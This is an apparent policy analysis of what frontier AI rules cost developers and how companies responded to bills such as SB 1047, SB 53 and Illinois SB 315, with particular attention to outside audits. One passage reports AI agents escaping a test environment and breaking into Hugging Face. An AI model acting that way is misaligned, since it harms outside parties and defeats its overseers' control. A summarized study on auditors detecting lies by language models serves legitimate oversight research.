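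A leak from an audit could easily cost a developer more than the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, with safeguards such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that companies resist giving access because of concerns about trade secrets and privacy. These concerns have some basis, since people have copied models' abilities and extracted their training data with only ordinary query access.

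Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could manage with less access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive in catching a developer passing off a false answer as the model's own. In a third task, detecting lies by language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. The first two tasks used small models built for the purpose, and the third used four open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the trade-offs could differ for frontier models. Still, a company that objects to an audit only because of its secrets might accept one that uses more queries instead of deeper access.

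Rules that require detailed proof or a judgment of adequacy put a developer's secrets most at risk. A disclosure rule usually reveals less detail, but it reveals it to everyone, including rivals. SB 53 allows developers to redact information if they justify the redactions, but trade groups still objected because they wanted no duty to disclose confidential information at all. A rule that requires a named test can reveal the least, if the developer only has to report that it ran the test.

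Developers can keep outside investigators' access very narrow when they set the terms themselves. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. The European Commission now has more say over access. A regulation in force since August 10, 2026, covers how developers must give the Commission's evaluators access and how the Commission protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

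### What a delay might cost

The risk of delay depends less on the type of rule than on whether an official has to approve the model before release.

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a new model adds $3 billion of revenue a year, or about $8.2 million a day, and the required tests cost $20 million. If the developer loses every sale it would have made while waiting, the delay costs more than the tests by the third day. A 30-day delay costs about $247 million, a 45-day delay $370 million and a 90-day delay $740 million. All three periods have appeared in proposals for federal review.

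The $3 billion is reasonable given that Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because a developer that sells less also spends less on running its models. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. A developer in that position keeps paying for most of its computers during a delay.

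The result depends heavily on three assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives very different answers.

| Cost of the delay, in $ millions | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales during the delay are lost | 247 | 370 | 740 |
| Review runs alongside 60 days of internal testing | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Rivals face the same delay | 99 | 148 | 296 |
| Sales are postponed and not lost | 25 | 37 | 74 |

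In the second row, the developer would have spent 60 days on its own tests anyway, and the review starts on the same day as those tests, so only a review longer than 60 days delays the launch. The same-day start is optimistic, because reviewers may need a nearly finished model. If a 45-day review can't start until day 30, it ends on day 75 and delays the launch by 15 days, which costs $123 million.

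The third row assumes that 60% of the original loss came from customers choosing a rival's newer model. If the rival also has to wait, only the other 40% remains. A rule that applies to every developer should therefore cause less resistance than one that applies to only one, unless important competitors are beyond its reach, for instance abroad. Anthropic seems to take a similar view, since thezvi reads its filing to mean that it would slow frontier model development only if the whole industry did.

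In the last row, customers wait for the delayed model. The developer still earns its $3 billion, but 45 days later, which costs it $37 million at an assumed 10% annual cost of capital. This figure holds only if the next model is also delayed. If the next model arrives on its original date, the current one is on sale for 45 fewer days, and the loss rises back toward $370 million.

Uncertainty about approval can add to these costs. Suppose officials approve 19 out of 20 models immediately but block the twentieth for a year. If a year's delay costs $3 billion, the average cost is $150 million per model, even though most models aren't delayed.

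Delay can also make a developer lose its research lead if the rule covers internal use. Thezvi describes Anthropic's core plan as using its models to build better ones. A rule that delays only the public release doesn't interfere with that work, but one that restricts internal use could hurt the developer far more than the lost sales.

### Liability, uncertainty and overlapping laws

Liability rises most under a broad performance-based rule, because a court decides only after an accident what counted as unreasonable. If a rule names a test, the company can cite passing it in its defense, though that may not settle the case. Disclosure rules also add some liability risk, since a published promise can become evidence against a company that breaks it. But developers can face lawsuits over harm without any new AI law, so only the risk a new rule adds counts as a cost of that rule. Anthropic warned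 investors about such suits and about the limits of its insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Vague duties cost money even if nothing goes wrong, as Kaplow's account of standards predicts. Rinehart complained that under the early RAISE bill, a developer could pass an independent audit and still have to meet a separate "reasonableness" standard, so the audit wouldn't settle whether the developer could release the model. Precise rules can create uncertainty too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts by then.

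Overlapping laws add to the work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. The EU's code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. New York has also given a state office the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the differences could grow.

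Obeying one of these duties rarely means breaking another. A company that reports everything within two days, for example, meets all of these deadlines. Differences in what the laws cover are harder to deal with. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, finds that they largely match on safety frameworks, risk assessment and publication but differ on which models and harms they include. The EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the US state bills leave out. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only require developers to say whether they used outsiders.

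When several governments regulate the same developer, management-based and disclosure rules add fairly little cost, because the developer can adapt one document for all of them. Prescriptive rules add more, because if two states name different tests for the same risk, the developer has to run both. California has tried to limit duplication by letting its emergency services office accept an equivalent or stricter federal law in place of some of the state's requirements.

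### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies should be more candid in securities filings than in lobbying letters, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable problem, so the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how much any of the risks would cost.

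Anthropic told investors that AI laws are changing quickly in many places and make it harder to predict how it can develop, release and sell its models, NDTV Profit reports. This complaint about legal uncertainty applies to rules of every form. No dollar figure for the cost of regulation seems to have come out of the filing.

Two of Anthropic's warnings are reasons to want some regulation. It said that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. If so, it gains from rules that make its rivals more careful. It also said that problems discovered after release could force it to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Testing that catches such problems earlier would save some of that money. A fair estimate of compliance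 costs would subtract those savings, but none of the published estimates does.

### Small companies and size thresholds

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs a safety framework, a reporting procedure and lawyers who understand the law whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. In The Future Society's figures, the larger model takes about 33 times as much investment as the smaller one, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much, so its share of the investment falls from 1.34% to 0.07%.

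Thresholds exempt most small companies. During the negotiations over SB 53, California's legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less must still report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It must also publish a transparency report, but this needs little more than a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions.

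New York's final law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, which excludes nearly every AI startup. The EU's threshold for its safety requirements is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but it covers only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers slightly above that level in early 2025.

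The number of companies covered could rise as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed compute threshold would then cover companies with smaller budgets. The revenue test exempts the small ones from the heavier duties, but a company's compliance costs jump once its revenue passes $500 million. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

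These exemptions make it hard to defend the claim that such laws crush startups. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, asked for rules that apply only to that group. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it made nearly the opposite complaint, that the law let small developers off. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small company can build a powerful and possibly risky model. They may have been worried about safety, or their larger members may have wanted smaller rivals to bear the same costs.

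## What did developers oppose in California's SB 1047, and was SB 53 easier to accept?

California legislators have passed two frontier AI bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. They offer the closest thing available to a before-and-after comparison. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Several of the largest developers had criticized SB 1047 in public letters, but legislative staff listed none of them among the opponents of SB 53.

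SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 in almost every respect, so we can't tell from developers' calmer response alone which change mattered. The letters about SB 1047 are more useful because companies used them to object to particular parts of that bill.

### The two bills, clause by clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed some duties on developers before they started training a model and others before they released it. SB 53 dropped the pre-training duties.

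| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Protocol good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care (management-based, performance-based) | Published framework on ten topics, with the content left to the developer (management-based, disclosure) |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm (performance-based, pre-release) | No ban, but a report is due by launch day (disclosure) |
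| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down promptly (prescriptive) | None |
| Cloud customers | Data centers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model (prescriptive) | None |
| Liability | State can sue for damages, with reasonable care as the test (performance-based) | None beyond existing law |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours (disclosure) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (disclosure) |
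| Publication | Redacted protocol and audit report (disclosure) | Framework and transparency reports (disclosure) |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 had few purely prescriptive parts and didn't require any specific test. A developer had to choose its own testing procedure, but it had to be good enough to show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer complies even if its procedure is weak, as long as it describes the procedure honestly and follows it.

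Some provisions of SB 1047 kept their form in SB 53 but became much less demanding. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft. Under SB 53, it doesn't have to report it, because such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Both are disclosure rules, so if companies objected less to the second, the form of the rule can't be the reason.

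SB 53's fines are also much smaller. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for each later one. Those fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent danger to the public. SB 53's fines also apply when nobody is in danger, for example if a company fails to publish its framework or breaks a promise in it.

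### What Anthropic asked for in July 2024

Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed request for changes, in a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic said it didn't support the bill as written but would if the legislature accepted all of its amendments.

Anthropic's main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". As the bill then stood, a developer's safety plan had to meet certain standards, and the state could sue for large penalties if the plan fell short, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. As an example, it said its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

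Under Anthropic's alternative, developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but the state wouldn't decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, violated its plan or lied about it, or if its model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

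Suppose a developer decides not to test whether its model can help make biological weapons. Under the July bill, the state could have sued the developer for inadequate testing. Under Anthropic's version, an honest plan without such tests would have been legal. If an attacker later used the model to kill many people, a court would have asked whether a careful developer would have run those tests.

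Anthropic thought this would make use of what developers know about their own systems. It also hoped to win over people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could ignore the risk "at their own peril". But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer anyway, the threat of a larger judgment does little more to deter it, and the victims may never collect.

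The letter is fairly good evidence that companies resist prescriptive rules, because Anthropic was willing to accept potentially enormous liability in exchange for control over its methods. But Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have written guidance and helped enforce the bill. It worried about the division's wide discretion and lack of experience in building models. The division would have influenced both the standards and their enforcement, so we can't tell from the letter which of the two Anthropic minded more.

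Competition may have mattered too. Anthropic described its framework as the first in the industry. If courts judged developers partly by the quality of their plans, a company that was already good at writing and following them would have an advantage.

Anthropic's other requests were about ordinary burdens. It wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, no rules for cloud customers, and whistleblower protections that excluded contractors. SB 53 later met most of the requests that SB 1047 didn't.

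| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the content of safety plans to developers | Partly | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency got some of its powers | Yes |
| Let courts weigh the quality of the plan after a catastrophe | Yes | No liability clause |
| Drop the cloud customer rules | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No | Yes |
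| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No | Yes |

The only large part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal missing from SB 53 is the liability the company had offered to accept. SB 53 therefore required less of Anthropic than its own proposal did, so Anthropic's support for the bill doesn't show that it prefers disclosure to rules based on outcomes.

### What the other opponents attacked

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it was a state law. In a letter of August 21, it argued that weapons risks are a national security matter for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board but objected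 to California's role in running them, not to what the protocols had to contain.

If OpenAI had objected only to a state imposing these duties, it could have asked Congress to adopt them. Its letter instead listed its support for voluntary commitments and for federal bills on a government AI safety institute, access to research computing and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these would have restricted the release of a model. The letter fits a sincere preference for federal law and a preference for no binding law equally well.

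Google's position was also general. Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta let anyone download its model weights, so a duty to prevent harm from modified copies would have been especially hard for it to meet. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open-source AI, shared the bill's aims but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

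The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, opposed almost every part of SB 1047. It predicted that hackers would exploit the required shutdown mechanism, and that the bill would violate the U.S. Constitution by burdening trade between states. It also opposed a requirement, in the version it was discussing, that an executive certify a model's risks to the state. The firm expected lawyers to respond by listing every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates less informative.

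The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of 14 organizations, including itself. It objected to the prescriptive rules on shutdowns and cloud customers, but it objected at least as much to liability for what other people did with a model and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer can't rule out that someone will turn it into a weapon.

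The Chamber and Andreessen Horowitz were objecting to a performance-based standard, and their complaint was almost the opposite of Anthropic's. They feared that nobody would settle the details until a company was already in court, while Anthropic feared that the state would settle them too early. A fixed test with a pass mark would have partly solved their problem but made Anthropic's worse. If companies disliked prescription most, the broad standard should have drawn much less criticism than it did.

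SB 1047's publication requirement drew the least opposition. Anthropic wanted it, and neither OpenAI nor the Chamber objected. Because these opponents were all responding to the same bill at the same time, their responses are better evidence than SB 53's easier passage that developers tolerate disclosure. Still, a company fighting a release ban has little reason to also object to a publication requirement.

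### False claims and fair complaints

SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents. That is many times the number of frontier developers, so most of them can't have been companies subject to its rules for developers. The Chamber's cosigners included the California Land Title Association and the Association of National Advertisers.

Some of the opposition rested on untrue claims. Critics at Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, said developers could go to prison if a model they released caused harm. *Big Tech and the little guy* reported that Wiener called this "false and absurd". Earlier versions of the bill did require executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so knowingly lying to the state could have been a crime, but releasing a model that later caused harm would not have been.

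The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators, also rejected claims that the bill would create a state license for AI, ban models above a certain size, or put an unremovable kill switch in models that people download.

Andreessen Horowitz was also wrong about who the bill would cover. The bill counted a modified model as a new covered model if someone used at least 3×10²⁵ operations to fine-tune, or further train, an existing covered model. The firm warned that at least three models already exceeded this number and that startups would soon follow. But its examples, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, had used that much computing power for their whole training, while a startup would have had to use that much on fine-tuning alone.

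However, the critics also had a valid objection to the same clause. In the June version, the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, so it could have covered more companies as computing got cheaper. Anthropic asked for a minimum of $10 million, and the final bill included one. Andreessen Horowitz also noticed that the definition of "full shutdown" didn't clearly limit the duty to models under the developer's control, and the final text added that limit.

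Because of these misunderstandings, the number of opponents is a poor measure of how strongly people objected to the actual form of the bill's rules. A startup founder who believed they could go to prison under the bill would have opposed it whether its rules were prescriptive, performance-based or neither.

### What the amendments changed

The bill became less demanding during 2024. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed a version that would have created a state body to oversee frontier models and required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would instead have required developers to assess their models after training and, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing them. The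 final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that didn't delay release.

The legislature made the largest concessions in August. It dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the state with a civil one, according to Fortune (2024). It also changed the legal standard for safety plans from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

The earlier wording required a safety plan to provide reasonable assurance that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The later wording required the plan to contain protections that would fulfill a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. If nobody knew how to measure whether a model could help design a new virus, a developer might be unable to give any assurance about that risk, but it could still take care by running the best tests available and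 matching its rivals' safeguards. Reasonable care is also a familiar test in negligence cases, and the bill listed four factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's plan compared with those of similar companies.

The change made the bill easier to satisfy, but it didn't remove the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. In a second letter, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. It thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable. Its main remaining worries were that a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors and that the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm had happened.

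Hardly any other major opponent changed its position. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. Removing the perjury clause and the new state office should have softened the Chamber's position at least a little if either had been its main objection. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, but nine senators voted against the weaker final version.

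Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, announced his support for the bill in late August. The industry was then split, but not neatly by business model. Meta's objections fit its open-source strategy, but OpenAI and Google also opposed or criticized the bill, even though they, like Anthropic, kept their best models on their own servers.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed, uses the same computing threshold. That objection can't fully explain the veto, unless he would accept a crude threshold when it triggered lighter duties.

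### Who accepted SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match the report, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that the law adopts key elements of it.

The legislature then weakened the bill further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits, and took away the attorney general's power to change who was covered. Companies would send their assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them. False statements made reasonably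 and in good faith would no longer be a violation.

SB 53 never included a release ban, a shutdown requirement or a liability clause, so these concessions were about cost, coverage, official power and publicity. Opponents still found plenty to object to in a bill without the most prescriptive duties.

Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI presented this as a way to avoid duplication, but it counts as mild resistance because it would also have let the company avoid some of California's requirements. The final law grants only a small part of the request, since it accepts equivalent federal rules only for incident reports.

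Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted further amendments, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. A year earlier, the California Chamber had told Newsom that it would support a new bill, perhaps one built on federal safety standards. It still objected to SB 53 but no longer called the whole bill unfixable.

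### Why the response was calmer

Several explanations other than the form of the rules fit the calmer response.

A company that could lose $100 million under SB 1047 stood to lose at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A frontier developer with billions in revenue has little financial reason to campaign publicly over a fine that size. But lower fines can't explain why the trade groups kept opposing SB 53 after its maximum fine fell by 90%.

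SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, with no rules for cloud providers and no duty to prevent harm from copies of a model that other people modify. This probably explains much of the difference in how startups and open-source groups responded to the two bills. It explains less about the responses of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which both bills would have covered.

SB 53 followed the advice of a report Newsom had commissioned, so a second veto was less likely. Companies gain little by attacking a bill they expect to become law, and may do better by quietly asking for amendments. If companies reasoned this way, they may have disliked SB 53 more than their silence suggests.

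SB 53 mostly required what developers already did, and so did parts of SB 1047. Anthropic noted in its July letter that 16 companies had promised in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks, and that most frontier companies already had one. But SB 1047 would have added an outside judgment of whether a framework was good enough.

The last explanation is the hardest to separate from the form of the rules. A disclosure rule can usually fit what a company already does, while a release ban does so only if the company is already willing to hold back its models. SB 53's light burden is therefore partly a result of its form. To separate the two, California would have needed to propose a disclosure law with SB 1047's fines or a release ban with SB 53's.

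### A lawsuit over a disclosure law

A developer has fought hard against an existing California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used to train a system. The first documents were due by January 1, 2026, and the law also covers systems released as far back as 2022, according to the California Legislature. Developers must post the documentation for a new system before its public release, but no official has to approve the documents.

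xAI sued California in federal court in late December 2025, days before the deadline. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak against its will, and leave it guessing how much detail to give. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Musk backed SB 1047 despite its release ban and much larger fines, but his AI company sued over AB 2013's requirement to describe its training data. If resistance increased with prescriptiveness, he should have resisted SB 1047 more than AB 2013. The content of the disclosure is a better explanation. A safety framework reveals how a company manages risk, which many companies were already happy to publish, while a description of training data may reveal how to build a competing model. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, whereas AB 2013 has no such general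 exception.

Musk's support for SB 1047 was only a public statement, which costs less than a lawsuit. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted constitutional challenges to the bill, but the veto left no law for a company to challenge.

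## Why did companies split over mandatory outside audits?

SB 1047 and SB 53 differed in almost every respect, so this section makes a narrower comparison by following one provision, the third-party audit, through several bills. A third-party audit is an assessment of a developer or its models by an outside body, and legislators in at least five states have considered requiring one. California and New York dropped the requirement in 2025. Illinois enacted it in 2026 with the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but within two months the companies were on opposite sides of a stronger version in Massachusetts.

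### What an auditor checks

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check both whether a developer did what it promised and whether its models are dangerous regardless of what it promised. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, then judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. A compliance auditor would check the records to see whether the developer ran the tests on time and gave the results to whoever approved the launch. An evaluator would assess whether the tests were any good, and would probably run others. A developer that promised only a few easy tests could do well in the compliance audit but badly in the evaluation.

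Records and interviews may be enough for a compliance audit, but an evaluator needs access to the model, and perhaps to models the company hasn't released. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors interview staff and see how the company allocates its computing power. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. These precedents are good evidence that safe access is possible, although financial auditors have long-established standards to work from and AI auditors don't.

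When outsiders assess a developer using private information, the developer can currently have a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what gets published. Even if a law requires an audit, a company that still picks and pays its auditor may shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying for audits. They also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

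Audit findings can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as management), a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. A yearly audit provides only the periodic review.

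### How the requirement failed in two states and passed in a third

| Bill | Outside audit or evaluation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yearly audit | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Audit, added in July 2025 | Removed before passage; developers only disclose whether they used outsiders |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Audit, in the initial version | Removed from the signed law; same disclosure duty as California |
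| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly compliance audit | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| H.B. 4668 (Michigan) | Mandatory outside assessment | Not close to approval in mid-2026 |
| S. 2630 (Massachusetts) | Disclosure of whether developers used outsiders | At an early stage in mid-2026 |
| Economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate version) | Yearly compliance audit, plus an evaluation at least every 120 days | In negotiation between the two chambers |

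The expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047 proposed outside evaluations of models. According to CSIS, California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 a month after the report. They had removed it by September, among other concessions to opponents. We can't tell how much opponents cared about the audits, but legislators evidently thought they did.

In New York, the audit requirement met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition" and was removed from the RAISE Act before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The final law also dropped the early bill's limits on releases. Even Will Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of staff time in the first year was well under $1 million, so large developers are unlikely to have fought the early bill mainly because of paperwork.

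The requirement then passed easily in Illinois. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), and the House approved it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether each large developer follows its own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary.

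Illinois enacted the kind of audit requirement that California and New York had dropped a year earlier. If companies resisted audits because of their form, they should have put up a similar fight in Illinois.

Since 2025, California had also begun requiring large developers to write safety frameworks, and New York was about to, so auditors would have something to check. There was more concrete evidence of the dangers, too. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, testified that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

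OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support the bill. It said California, New York and Illinois were starting to create "a de facto national framework", as quoted in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, said the company was pushing for similar laws in other states. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to align with all three states' requirements. It was preparing to comply more than a year and a half before the first audits, so the law probably added little to its existing plans.

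Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said SB 315 mirrored safety testing that leading developers already did voluntarily. This is only partly true of the audits. Some developers had let outsiders test their models, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. An Illinois auditor will see more than that, and the company can't cancel the audit if it expects an embarrassing result. Both companies accepted a real but fairly small loss of control.

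### "All liability and no standards"

The objections in Illinois came mainly from groups that represent many companies. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But SB 315 requires audits only for companies that train a model above the computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year.

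Kudon also complained that audits would make Illinois's law different from California's and New York's, which could undermine the common standard that companies wanted. This was a better argument, since the audit was the main way Illinois went further than the other two states. OpenAI also wanted a common standard but still supported the bill.

The trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple, objected to SB 315. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors" under rules that were "all liability and no standards", according to an article reposted by SoylentNews.

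Kovacevich was right that the auditors were untested. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favor audits, say the field still needs an accreditation program. Illinois's lead time gives the field almost 18 months to develop, but that may not be enough. The worry about exposing sensitive systems applies less to this kind of audit, because an auditor can check much of a company's compliance from documents and interviews.

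The complaint about standards is a request for more prescriptive rules. If Illinois had named the tests that developers must run and the scores their models must reach, auditors would have had much less discretion and companies would have known in advance how to pass. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about the phrase "reasonable care" in SB 1047.

But SB 315 does give auditors a standard: the developer's own framework. A company that promises a lot risks a bad report, so the law may encourage companies to promise less. A list of minimum tests set by the state would help with that problem. If Chamber of Progress sincerely wants standards, it should support a bill with such a list. If it opposes that bill for being too rigid, its complaint about missing standards was probably just a convenient argument.

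Supporters thought the objections exaggerated the burden. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the bill's requirements modest given the scale of the technology, and said even the developers seemed unable to predict their systems' behavior reliably. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, said the audits were meant to ensure that companies complied. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, largely agreed with critics who wanted a national standard, and said states "shouldn't be doing this." But he said Congress hadn't acted and the technology was developing too quickly to wait.

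### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal would have outsiders judge the models themselves. In July 2026, the state Senate included it in a large economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026).

Each large developer would have to publish a report on its models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. It would also have to hire an outside party each year to audit its compliance, much as in Illinois, and commission an independent evaluation of its models at least every 120 days.

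The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and could question the developer about them. It would say whether it agreed with the developer's risk report and whether the report's redactions were appropriate. It would also assess how well the models could automate AI research, and whether this made catastrophe more likely or risks harder to control. It would publish its findings with limited redactions. The developer could protect its secrets by requiring evaluators to work on its premises and restricting their note-taking and copying.

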